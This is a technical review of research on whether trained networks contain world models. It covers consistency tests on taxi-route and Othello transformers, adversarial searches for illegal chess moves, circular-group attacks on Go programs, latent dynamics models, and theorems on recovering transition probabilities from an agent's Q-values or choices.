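A probe can recover the correct board from a network's activations even if the network's behaviour does not fit one consistent board. For example, the network might treat a move as legal after one sequence of moves but illegal after another that leads to the same position. Researchers have tested for such inconsistencies using only the network's output.

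### Same state, same future

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts from the rule that if two histories lead to the same state, the same continuations are possible after both. For example, two Othello games that reach the same board with the same player to move have the same legal continuations. The converse also holds in any world with finitely many states where each move leads to exactly one next state. The Myhill-Nerode theorem shows that two states in such a world must differ in at least one possible continuation, unless they are duplicates.

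A network that allowed exactly the legal next moves in every state would satisfy both halves of the rule, but being almost right guarantees much less. Vafa and colleagues use the example of a simplified Connect 4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that keeps no record of the game and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states.

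Two columns and two rows are enough to show how a longer test works. Suppose the first disc goes into column 1 in game A and into column 2 in game B. Both columns are still open in both games, so the next move cannot separate the two boards. Longer sequences can. Three of them are legal in game B but break the rules of game A at their last move: 1-1, 1-2-1 and 2-1-1. Vafa and colleagues use such sequences to define three scores:

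- *Distinction recall* is the share of these sequences that the network also allows in B but not in A. The random program allows everything in both games, so it scores 0 out of 3.
- *Distinction precision* is the share of the network's own separating sequences that are correct. If the network separated the boards by 1-1 and 2-2, it would score one half, because 2-2 is not legal in B.
- *Compression precision* uses two histories that lead to the same board, such as 1-2 and 2-1. The pair scores 1 if the network allows the same continuations after both, and 0 if it allows any continuation after only one of them.

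Networks give almost every move some probability, so the researchers counted a move as allowed if its probability was above 1%. They sampled 30 continuations for each compression test instead of checking them all, so the true scores could be lower than reported.

### Taxi routes without a consistent map

Vafa and colleagues applied these measures to transformers trained on directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. Each sequence contained a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "east". One network learned from shortest routes, another from the shortest routes under varied traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets. The state is the current intersection and the destination.

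| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection decoded by a linear probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, varied traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first two networks often failed to separate different states, and even the third treated identical states differently in half of the tests. Judged only by the first two columns, all three would seem to have learned the map. The third network's compression score was perfect when the researchers compared only the next turn, so its inconsistencies appear only further along the route.

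The traffic result needs some caution because earlier turns in a route hold information about which streets are slow, so a good predictor might favour different continuations after two histories that reach the same corner. A test with detours avoids this problem because it checks only whether the route is valid. In this test, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one. The network trained on shortest routes produced valid routes 99% of the time with no detours, 69% when they replaced 1% of turns, and 8% when they replaced 10%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 97% of the time with half of its turns replaced, although it had also trained on about 30 times as many sequences.

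Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each network's routes. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route could not be followed without one. The random-walk network's map had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the map was much closer to the real one. Random errors in following an accurate map therefore do not fully explain the network's mistakes.

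### Othello after random and championship games

The same study tested the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had released.

| Training games | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |

The network trained on random games gets a nearly perfect score, so the many local rules found among its neurons together produce consistent behaviour. This is the best behavioural evidence that it has a model of the board, and it does not depend on probes.

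The championship network almost never treated two move histories that led to the same board as equivalent. This may be partly because it predicts what a strong player would do. The order of earlier moves can reveal something about the players, as in Karvonen's chess networks, and so affect which legal moves exceed the 1% threshold. But the network also did badly on the detour test, which measures only whether moves are legal. All its games were legal without detours, but only 5% were legal when the researchers replaced 10% of its moves with random legal ones.

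That drop is less extreme than it looks, because one illegal move makes a whole game of up to 60 moves count as a failure. A network that made a legal move 95% of the time would complete only about 5% (0.95⁶⁰) of 60-move games. Li and colleagues had measured nearly the same error rate per move for this network on new championship games. The detours seem to remove an advantage the network has when it continues its own familiar play, but they do not show that it loses track of the whole board.

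Networks learn the rules better from random games because every legal move occurs in them. In championship games, a legal but terrible move is about as rare as an illegal one, so a network trained to predict the next move gains little from telling the two apart. The championship collection was also much smaller, and nobody has separated the effects of size and content in these two networks.

### What a network carries over to a new task

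A network could behave consistently in the task it trained for without relying on the same states when it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test this with what they call an inductive-bias probe. An inductive bias is a tendency to extrapolate from limited examples in one way and not another. Despite its name, the method does not read activations. For Othello, it works as follows:

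1. Give every board a random label of 0 or 1, so that the label depends only on the board.
2. Fine-tune the network, meaning train it a little further, on 100 labelled move sequences.
3. Record its predictions for other sequences.
4. Start again from the original network with new random labels, until there are 100 fine-tuned versions.

If the network extrapolates from the board, it should make the same prediction in every version for two sequences that reach the same board, and often different predictions for two that reach different boards. Two scores measure these requirements, one for respecting states and one for distinguishing them, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

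A transformer that had learned to make legal Othello moves 99.9% of the time scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer fine-tuned from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had therefore made the network no better at the first task and worse at the second.

The boards it merged were often ones with the same legal next moves. The score for distinguishing two different boards was 0.46 when they shared their legal moves and 0.63 when they did not. All five network designs in the study showed this gap. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the board itself, those of one design, Mamba, often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. Vafa and colleagues describe such a network as recovering "enough of" the board to work out the next move.

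This result can be consistent with the nearly perfect 2024 scores for random-game Othello because the two tests measure different things. A network that could no longer tell two boards apart would make mistakes later, when their legal moves diverged, and the 2024 network made very few. Networks like it may keep the full board, while training on a small new task most easily picks up the features that matter for the next move. That would be unsurprising if the new task mainly uses the last layer, where Hazineh and colleagues found that the board representation no longer affects the prediction.

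The scores also depend on how much fine-tuning the network gets. With 10 examples instead of 100, the transformer scored 0.86 for respecting states and 0.36 for distinguishing them. With 500, it scored 0.58 and 0.85. Training on Othello did help with less arbitrary tasks. When transformers learned to report which colour had more discs on the board, accuracy was 95.6% after training on Othello and 75.4% without it, so that training must have taught them something useful about the board.

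### Accurate orbits and false laws of gravity

The 2025 study began with physics. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an *R*² above 0.9999. They then tested whether it had an inductive bias towards Newton's law of gravitation,

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *F* is the force between a planet and the sun, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.

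They fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, using 1% of the true values as examples, and its predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger experiment, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by the network's predictions. For one sample of solar systems, the best formula was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). Four other samples each gave a different formula, and none was close to Newton's law. When a simple method was given the true masses, positions and velocities, symbolic regression recovered the correct law from its predictions every time.

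A small planet's mass hardly affects its path, so the network might not have been able to infer the planets' masses. The larger experiment therefore included two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data, leaving only the distance to be worked out within each system.

A network can predict orbits accurately and still fail to predict forces. Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits decades before Newton explained those shapes, and a network might similarly continue a curve from its earlier points. The failure on forces is evidence that learning to predict orbits did not produce Newton's concepts in a reusable form. The network may still track positions and velocities in some way that suits its original task.

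### Forcing illegal moves in chess

The tests described so far mostly sample situations at random. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, instead search for situations in which a chess network fails. They call a network *sound* if its chosen move is legal after every legal sequence of moves. One counterexample disproves soundness, and the test needs no probability threshold, unlike the compression and distinction scores.

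The researchers trained 24 transformers with GPT-2's design on chess transcripts. They used three sets of random games and three sets of games by people or chess engines, and combined each with four training methods. An opponent then played White against the network and always made legal moves. The opponent won the test if the network replied with an illegal one. Balogh and Jelasity compared five ways for the opponent to choose a move:

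- **Illegal-move attack:** run the network on every legal move and pick the one after which some illegal reply is most probable.
- **Board attack:** pick the move after which a probe reads the board least accurately.
- **Detour attack:** pick the legal move that the network considers least likely, as in the 2024 study.
- **Random play:** pick any legal move.
- **The network's own choice:** pick the legal move that the network considers most likely.

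The networks trained on the largest datasets made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games, but none was sound. Against the network trained to predict the next move in 10 million random games, the illegal-move attack succeeded in 97% of games, random play in 67% and the network's own choice in 17%. The attack worked about equally well when the networks sampled from their four most probable moves instead of always playing the top one. The researchers infer that the attack finds whole regions of positions that a network handles badly, not just isolated errors.

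Larger datasets made the networks harder to defeat. Training on human games also seemed to help in the first tests, which each began with 10 moves from a game in the training data. Under the strongest attack in these tests, the network trained to predict the next move in 16 million Lichess games made an illegal move in only about 38% of games. Balogh and Jelasity then repeated the test with random legal openings.

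| Opening | Illegal move against random play | Illegal move under the illegal-move attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from a training game | 10.7% | about 38% |
| 20 random moves | 24.4% | 66.7% |
| 40 random moves | 36.0% | 78.5% |
| 60 random moves | 49.5% | 86.4% |

The network's apparent soundness therefore depended on familiar positions. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that a network trained on good games puts most of its probability on a few sensible moves, which tends to keep the game in positions the network handles well. Random openings can take the game outside those positions.

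Networks did worse in the final results when training showed them all the legal moves at each point instead of the one a player chose, although this might be expected to teach the rules better. The Lichess version failed in 91% of games against random play. Many of these networks broke down suddenly once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks have no abstract representation of the board. A simpler explanation is that GPT-2 learns separate weights for each place in a sequence, and the weights for later places were never trained.

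### Are the decoded chess boards idle?

Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that, in most of their networks, the board found by a probe has no causal role in choosing the move. They give several reasons:

- The board attack was often weak. Against the next-move network trained on 10 million random games, it succeeded less often than random play.
- Training a network to output the board along with its moves made almost no difference to soundness.
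- When the board attack did force an illegal move, the decoded board usually showed that the move was illegal. Only 14% of these moves in the 10-million-game network, and 19% in the Lichess network, would have been legal on the decoded board.
- The changes to the activations that would most improve the probe's reading were almost perpendicular to those that would most improve the move prediction.

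The third finding is the most striking because the correct board was available while the network made a move that contradicted it. But all these probes read the last layer. The edits by Karvonen and by Hazineh and colleagues worked in the middle layers but hardly at all in the last, which suggests that a network has already used the board by then. The new results fit this account, so they are evidence against a causal role for the board in the last layer, but not for the boards in earlier layers. To settle this, researchers would need to edit the middle layers during a successful attack and check whether correcting the board there also corrects the move.

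### Superhuman Go programs and circular groups

The best-known failures of systems trained by reward come from Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when the research began, learns much as AlphaZero does.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training it took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The first successful adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which lost the game under the computer rules in use. That trick is little evidence of how well KataGo understands the board, and the researchers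 blocked it with a simple restriction on passing.

The next adversary exploited a deeper weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captured the whole group, although KataGo could have saved it earlier. The adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, 95.7% when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, and 72% when KataGo ran 10 million, far more than it takes to beat the best human players. The adversary loses to amateurs, so it does not win by being good at Go. Human experts learned to use the same trick against several superhuman programs without help from a computer.

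KataGo's search uses the true rules of Go, so it computes the effect of each move correctly. The error is in the network's evaluation of which groups are safe, and even a very large search often fails to correct it. The network tracks the safety of groups well enough to beat professionals, but it fails on groups of a particular shape that a beginner can learn to handle.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three attempts at repair:

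- **Training on the weakness.** KataGo's developer began some self-play games from positions with circular groups. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary, but a retrained adversary beat a version from December 2023 in 65% of games at 4,096 simulations per move. Another beat a version from May 2024 in 56% of games at 65,536.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** The researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The final program beat nearly all the earlier adversaries. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computing as the program, won 81% of games at 512 simulations.
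- **A different network.** They replaced KataGo's convolutions with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from building up the board out of small neighbourhoods. Circular groups defeated this program too.

Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the circular group that differed in size, position or the stones inside the ring. People hardly notice these differences. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs lack a general concept of circular shapes, even after training on many examples where the shape decides the game. The results support this, since a program with the general concept should not need separate training on each variant. The researchers think self-play may be the cause, because an opponent with the same weakness never exploits it.

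### High reward with inaccurate predictions

A system's moves reveal its predictions only indirectly. Some systems have a separate component that predicts what will happen, so researchers can check its predictions directly. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, October 2026) does this for three such systems, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM. All three were trained to predict dynamics, so what they learned about dynamics did not emerge from training on reward or moves alone. They still show how far success at a task can diverge from accurate prediction, even in systems trained for both.

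Each system turns its observations into a list of numbers, the latent state, and has a learned function that predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call the model *faithful* if two conditions hold. Different states of the environment must have different latent states, and

*f̂*(*r*(*s*), *a*) = *r*(*f*(*s*, *a*)),

where *s* is the true state, *a* the action, *f* the true dynamics, *f̂* the learned dynamics and *r* the map from true states to latent ones. In other words, predicting inside the model must give the same result as letting the world move on and then observing it.

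*Latent rollout consistency* (LRC) measures how well a system predicts its latent states without new observations. The system is given the start of an episode and the actions that followed, and predicts one latent state after another. LRC is the *R*² between the predicted latent state after a given number of steps and the one that the system computes from the real observations. A perfect model scores 100% after any number of steps.

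The table shows results for CartPole, in which a controller moves a cart along a rail to swing a hinged pole upright and balance it.

| System and input | LRC after 10 steps | LRC after 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, true physical state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, one image and true velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM, true physical state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM, one image and true velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

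In the second row, the reward is nearly unchanged, but the predictions are almost worthless after 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time. In the last row, the predictions are good but the reward is low. TD-MPC2 learns its controller along with its model, and the researchers suggest the controller may compensate for bad predictions. LeWM learns without reward and plans afterwards, so it depends on its predictions, but swinging the pole up takes much longer than 30 steps.

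The predictions may still have been useful to the controller despite the low scores. The test episodes used random actions to cover many states. A model could be accurate only in the states where its controller usually takes the cart, or only for the few steps that the controller needs.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also constructed a case where decoding is perfect but the dynamics are wrong. They gave a planner the true CartPole simulator instead of a learned model and added increasing amounts of noise to the simulator. The planner's representation was the physical state itself, so decoding stayed perfect at every noise level while LRC and reward both fell. A probe tests the representation at one moment at a time, so it cannot detect errors in the step from one moment to the next. In another version, they kept the dynamics exact and added noise to the representation. Reward could then stay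 high while LRC collapsed, so a low LRC does not always mean that the dynamics are wrong.

The study covers three systems and simple physical tasks, and presents its results as counterexamples, not as a claim about all such models. The results show that high reward is not enough to infer an accurate transition model. That inference is even weaker for a model-free agent, because its training never scores a prediction of the next state.

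### Is a partial model still a model?

One reply to these failures is that a model need not be complete. A street map with missing roads is still a map, and a blindfold chess player may attempt an illegal move while remembering most of the position. The 2025 criteria of Li and colleagues explicitly allow a model that works only for some states. On this view, the failed tests refute the claim that a network has learned its whole world, but few of the probing studies made that claim.

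The reply is right that some model exists. The Lichess network almost always finds a legal move in ordinary positions, including far more positions than it could have memorised, and edits to the chess and Othello networks changed their moves in specific ways. These results are still evidence of a model even if a network fails in an unusual position.

But anyone who makes this reply also has to specify where the model holds, or no failure could count against it. "This network tracks the board in games like those it trained on" is a testable claim, and the random openings in chess show why the restriction is needed. The type of error matters too. Occasional slips would suggest an accurate model used unreliably. But the distorted map of Manhattan, the regions of chess positions where illegal moves cluster, and the repeated losses of circular groups in Go all suggest rules that fit the usual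 cases and fail systematically outside them.

Claims about transition models need the most care because errors in these models build up with every step that a planner looks ahead, whereas a record of the current board can be good enough for choosing the next move. How accurate a model must be also depends on the task. A driver who always takes the shortest route needs to know less of the map than one who may have to travel between any two places. Researchers have tried to prove how broad a task's demands must be before a system needs an accurate model to meet them.

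## When training for reward or prediction requires a world model

The best-known attempt at such a proof is the *good regulator theorem*, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 in "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does with a room. The theorem is much weaker than its title, which suggests that good control requires a world model. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the theorem technically establishes only that some optimal regulator always responds to the same state in the same way.

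Conant and Ashby treat this fixed pairing of states and responses as the regulator's model. But by this definition, even a regulator that gives the same response to every state has a model. If a freezing room always needs full heating, a heater stuck at full power is an optimal regulator, although its behaviour contains almost no information about how the room's temperature changes.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) do not accept this as meaningful evidence of a model. They and others have since proved a different kind of result, in which an outsider can calculate the environment's transition probabilities from an agent's actions or Q-values. These results depend on how varied the agent's tasks are, because an agent with one narrow task may perform it perfectly without those probabilities.

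### Different worlds, same values

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, and each step of delay multiplies the reward's value by a discount factor of 0.9. An action that leaves the agent *d* steps from the goal has a Q-value of 0.9^*d*. If squares X and Y are both two steps from the goal, moving north has a Q-value of 0.9² = 0.81 whether it leads to X or Y, so even perfect Q-values for this goal don't show which square lies to the north.

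Suppose there is a second goal, one step from X and three steps from Y. For this goal, moving north is worth 0.9 if it leads to X and 0.9³ = 0.729 if it leads to Y. An outsider who knows the layout of the goals could therefore use the agent's Q-value for the second goal to work out where the move leads.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the general definition. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same result for

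E[*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ*v*(*s*′)]

for every state *s*, every policy and every function *v* in those sets. The policy chooses the action *a*, the model supplies the reward *r* and the next state *s*′, γ is the discount factor, and E stands for the average over chance. Planning with values consists of repeating this calculation, so a planner that needs only those policies and functions would do equally well with either model.

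Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can only narrow the set of equivalent models, and that with enough of them only the true model remains. For example, in an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, the transition probabilities have 360 free parameters. If the rewards are known, agreement on 4 independent policies and 5 independent functions leaves at most 200 of these parameters undetermined. Agreement on the same 4 policies and 10 independent functions determines all 360.

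The researchers see value equivalence as an advantage because a network of limited size can use its capacity for what planning needs. They think this explains part of the success of MuZero and similar systems. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) restates that, as a result, a model learned this way can leave out aspects of the environment unrelated to the task. This makes it less surprising that systems in the previous section earned high reward with inaccurate models of the dynamics.

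### Recovering the dynamics from Q-values

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) studies when an agent's Q-values determine the environment's dynamics. Ordinary Q-learning adjusts the Q-values until they are consistent with a fixed environment. The paper's method, *P-learning*, instead holds the agent's Q-values, policy and reward functions fixed and adjusts a candidate transition model until the model is consistent with them, without using the real environment.

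When the number of states is finite, the problem is a set of linear equations. For each state *s* and action *a*,

*M P*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *P*(*s*, *a*) lists the unknown probabilities of the possible next states and *Q*(*s*, *a*) lists the action's Q-values, one for each goal. The matrix *M* has a row for each goal and a column for each possible next state. Each entry is the reward for arriving in that state plus the discounted value of continuing from there. In the example with squares X and Y, the matrix is:

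| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| **First goal** | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| **Second goal** | 0.9 | 0.729 |

Suppose wind sometimes blows the agent off course, and moving north has Q-values of 0.81 and 0.8145. The first row shows only that the two probabilities add up to 1. The second row then gives 0.9*p* + 0.729(1 − *p*) = 0.8145, so the probability *p* of reaching X is 0.5.

Letcher and colleagues prove that the basic version of P-learning ends at

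*P* = *M*⁺*Q* + (*I* − *M*⁺*M*)*P*₀.

Here *M*⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which acts like division even when *M* has no ordinary inverse, *I* is the identity matrix, and *P*₀ is the method's initial guess. If the goals provide enough independent equations, the second term is zero and the guess has no effect. Otherwise, the guess determines whatever the Q-values don't. With only the first goal and an initial guess of 0.9 for X and 0.1 for Y, the method would return the guess unchanged.

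Small errors in the Q-values can also cause much larger errors in the estimate of *p*. If the agent's Q-value for the second goal is off by 0.01, the estimate changes by about 0.06. If the second goal were 11 steps from X and 13 from Y, the same error would change the estimate by about 0.17, because discounting shrinks the difference between a goal's value from X and its value from Y when the goal is far away.

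How many goals suffice depends on how random the environment is. These results hold for almost every choice of reward functions.

| Environment with finitely many states | Goals that suffice |
|---|---|
| No chance | 1 |
| At most *N* possible next states, and we know which | *N* − 1 |
| At most *N* possible next states, but we don't know which | 2*N* − 1 |
| No restriction on the next state | As many as there are states |

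The "almost every" in the first row excludes reward functions that produce exact ties. A reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere often produces them, which is why one goal was not enough in the example, even without wind. Adding a small random number to each state's reward breaks the ties. Each state then has its own value, and we can find where an action leads by looking for the state whose value matches the action's Q-value. This method fails when an action's outcome is random, because a mixture of two states can have the same average value as a third.

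Letcher and colleagues prove that using many policies or discount factors with a single goal cannot, in general, replace using many goals. For any number of states of four or more, there are environments that no single reward function can identify, even given the Q-values for every policy at every discount factor.

### What a few goals reveal in practice

Letcher and colleagues tested the theory in FourRooms, a grid of 68 open cells divided into four rooms. They trained agents on a few goals, recovered a transition model from the Q-values, and used that model to plan for goals the agents had not trained on. The table compares the reward from these plans with the best possible reward.

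| Version | Training goals | Reward on unseen goals |
|---|---|---|
| Moves always work | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy: half of all moves veer off by 90° | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting: four cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

The first two results also relied on help. In the version without chance, the researchers added random numbers to the rewards to prevent ties. In the windy version, they restricted the next states to the current cell and its four neighbours. With five candidates, four goals are exactly what the theory requires. Only the teleporting version did better than the theory guarantees, since the theorem calls for 68 goals, and this is probably partly because 64 of the 68 cells are deterministic.

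Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints and a continuous range of positions. Here the theory for the usual kind of reward requires goals that cover the whole space, but the researchers trained each agent on only four goals, each a fingertip position. The Q-values had a large normalised error of 0.57, but the recovered model's error was 0.00012. P-learning depends on how the values of successive states relate, so it may tolerate errors that affect neighbouring states alike.

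Some of this accuracy could come from the method's initial guess that the arm hardly moves, which is probably almost right over one short time step. Planning is a harder test, because a model in which nothing moves is useless for planning a movement. The researchers trained new policies inside the recovered model to reach a fingertip position twice as far out, a particular pair of joint angles and a target velocity. All three policies were close to optimal in the real simulation, although none of the original training rewards had depended on velocity.

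An arm already swinging towards a target position will reach it sooner, so an accurate Q-value for that position goal has to reflect how fast the arm is moving.

Letcher and colleagues then trained Reacher agents with networks of 42 different sizes. The networks that earned more reward also yielded more accurate models, and the two rankings were almost the same (a rank correlation of 0.98). This does not show that an accurate model causes good performance, since larger networks may learn everything better.

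In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, Letcher and colleagues trained one agent on positions and another on velocities. The world models they extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. The researchers conclude that agents with very different goals can encode similar models. However, they used the same extraction procedure on both agents, and its biases could also produce shared errors.

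P-learning works only for agents that learn Q-values and observe the full state, and it has not been tested in very large environments. The theorem of Richens and colleagues requires less access, because an outsider only needs to observe the agent's behavior.

### Extracting probabilities from choices

Richens and colleagues consider an agent that accepts a goal as input and then acts. A goal may consist of several subgoals in order, such as visiting one state and then another, or may offer a choice between two such sequences. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

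- The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that do not change.
- The agent can observe the whole state and can eventually get from any state to any other.
- The agent always responds in the same way to the same history and goal.
- For every goal with up to *n* subgoals, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The number δ is its failure rate.

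To find the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to *s*′, the researchers give the agent an either-or goal. The agent has to repeatedly go to *s*, take *a* and observe the result, aiming to land in *s*′ either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. Its choice of action reveals which option it is pursuing.

Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the agent has 10 attempts. The chances of success for some values of *r* are:

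| *r* | Landing in *s*′ at most *r* times | Landing in *s*′ more than *r* times |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |

An optimal agent chooses "more than" up to *r* = 6 and "at most" from *r* = 7. It would switch there only if the probability were between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 attempts, the range would be roughly a tenth as wide. An imperfect agent may pick the wrong option when the two are nearly equally likely, which makes the estimate less precise.

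Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ of a transition probability *P* satisfies

|P̂ − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For *P* = 0.7, the error is at most 0.07 for an agent with a failure rate of 10% on goals with up to 100 subgoals, and the bound is about the same for an agent with a failure rate of 90% on goals with up to 1,000 subgoals. Even a low success rate on very long goals therefore implies accurate information about the dynamics. Rare events are an exception. If *P* is 0.001, the first agent's bound is about 0.005, five times *P*, so the agent need not have learned whether the event can happen at all.

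In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents always failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The researchers could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error. As the agents learned to handle goals of greater length *n*, the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, as in the theorem.

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) objects that these goals feel unnatural and that succeeding at them is equivalent to modelling the transition probabilities. The objection has force, because deciding whether something will happen more than seven times in ten is close to estimating its probability, so an agent that decides correctly must represent that probability in some form. Richens and colleagues reply in effect that the proof needs only a small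 set of such goals and that other kinds of task probably suffice too. Until someone proves the result for more ordinary goals, the theorem is a weak guide to what an agent must learn to cook or drive.

The theorem also assumes that nothing is hidden from the agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) extend this work to settings with hidden information and uncertainty.

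### Why short-sighted agents are exempt

Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem about agents whose goals concern only the next state. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices can't be used to infer any limits on the individual transition probabilities. If one action reaches the goal with probability 0.6 and another with 0.4, the agent picks the first. It would do the same if the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, because it needs to know only which action is best.

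Next-move prediction can require a world model even though training scores each move separately. The model must predict the next move after every history, so long continuations can make a world model necessary, as long goals can in training for reward. By the Myhill-Nerode argument in the previous section, a perfect predictor of legal moves must distinguish any two boards that allow different continuations, though an almost perfect one need not.

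### Changed environments require causal knowledge

The 2025 theorem is about an agent that faces new goals in the same environment, while Richens and Everitt had earlier studied an agent with the same goal in a changed environment. Suppose a doctor estimates from a patient's temperature whether the patient has an infection. On a new ward, every patient has taken a drug that lowers fever, so a normal temperature is much weaker evidence that a patient is healthy. To adjust without retraining, the doctor needs to know that infections cause fever and that lowering the fever does not remove the infection, not just how often infection and fever occur together.

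In the theorem, the environment is a network of variables that influence one another, and a change sets or alters some of them. The agent is told which change has occurred and must choose well without further training. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all such tasks, the best decisions under all these changes determine the complete causal network behind the agent's reward, including variables the agent can't observe. They again look for switches, mixing different changes in varying proportions to find the mixture at which the best decision flips.

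If the agent's decisions are only nearly optimal, the recovered network is approximate and may lack some weak causal links. The researchers also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after any of these changes.

Richens and colleagues combine the two theorems to conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. An agent can plan for any goal if it has the right transition probabilities. But if infection and fever change in the same time step, the same probabilities can fit both a world where infection causes fever and one where fever causes infection.

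The causal theorem applies only to agents that are competent under changes to every variable in the environment, which is a demanding requirement for any real agent. It also covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as diagnoses. That excludes all the games discussed so far, where each move changes the board. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases but have not proved it.

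### Recoverable or represented

The main weakness of all these theorems as evidence about what is inside a network is that an outsider may be able to recover a model from an agent's outputs even if no part of the agent represents that model separately.

An agent could consist entirely of a table that lists an action for every combination of history and goal. For the either-or goals above, its entries are "more than" for every *r* up to 6 and "at most" from 7 onwards. A researcher can calculate from this switch that the transition probability is about 0.7, but no entry contains this number, and the agent never calculates with it. The theorem applies to this table just as it does to an agent that plans with an explicit model.

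Richens and colleagues accept that they have proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They add that the agent's activations must also encode the model, because those activations determine the policy. This is correct only for the activations from many runs taken together, because recovering a single probability requires the agent's responses to a series of goals. In any one run, the activations need to contain only enough information to choose the next action.

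The formal criteria of Li and colleagues are stricter, because they require a simple function to read the model from the activations. P-learning may have to solve equations involving the values of every state, or train a new neural network to satisfy them. Both methods are very powerful compared with the probes researchers normally accept, and much of the computation that turns Q-values into a transition model happens outside the agent.

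Unlike probes, neither P-learning nor the method of Richens and colleagues trains on labelled examples of the answer. The information about the dynamics must therefore come from the agent or from assumptions the researchers build in, such as the list of neighbouring cells in windy FourRooms. This makes these methods better evidence than a probe about where the information came from, but worse evidence about the form it takes in the agent.

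The Reacher experiment shows why the form matters. The agents had trained only on fingertip positions, and the researchers used the recovered model to plan movements to a target velocity. Letcher and colleagues describe this as a hidden ability of the agents to generalise. But the result depended on the researchers' extraction method and planner as well as the agents' Q-values, so it does not show that the agents could use the information this way themselves.

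Because a network's size is limited, there is reason to expect it to learn something more compact than a table, as with Othello in the first section. Letcher and colleagues also cite a proof that, in some families of environments, the dynamics have an exponentially shorter description than the optimal Q-values. A network that has to serve many goals could then save capacity by computing its actions from one shared model. This is plausible, and the Sokoban agent's weights show that training can produce at least part of a transition model. But the theorems place no limit on the agent's size, so they don't prove this argument.

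Richens and colleagues criticize the evidence from interventions. To count as having a world model under this test, a network must respond to an edited state as it would to a real change in the world. They argue that this test assumes the network adapts well to changes, which by the 2024 theorem already implies a causal model, so the reasoning risks being circular. The Othello and Sokoban experiments avoid this problem because researchers measured the response instead of assuming it, and some of the edits failed.

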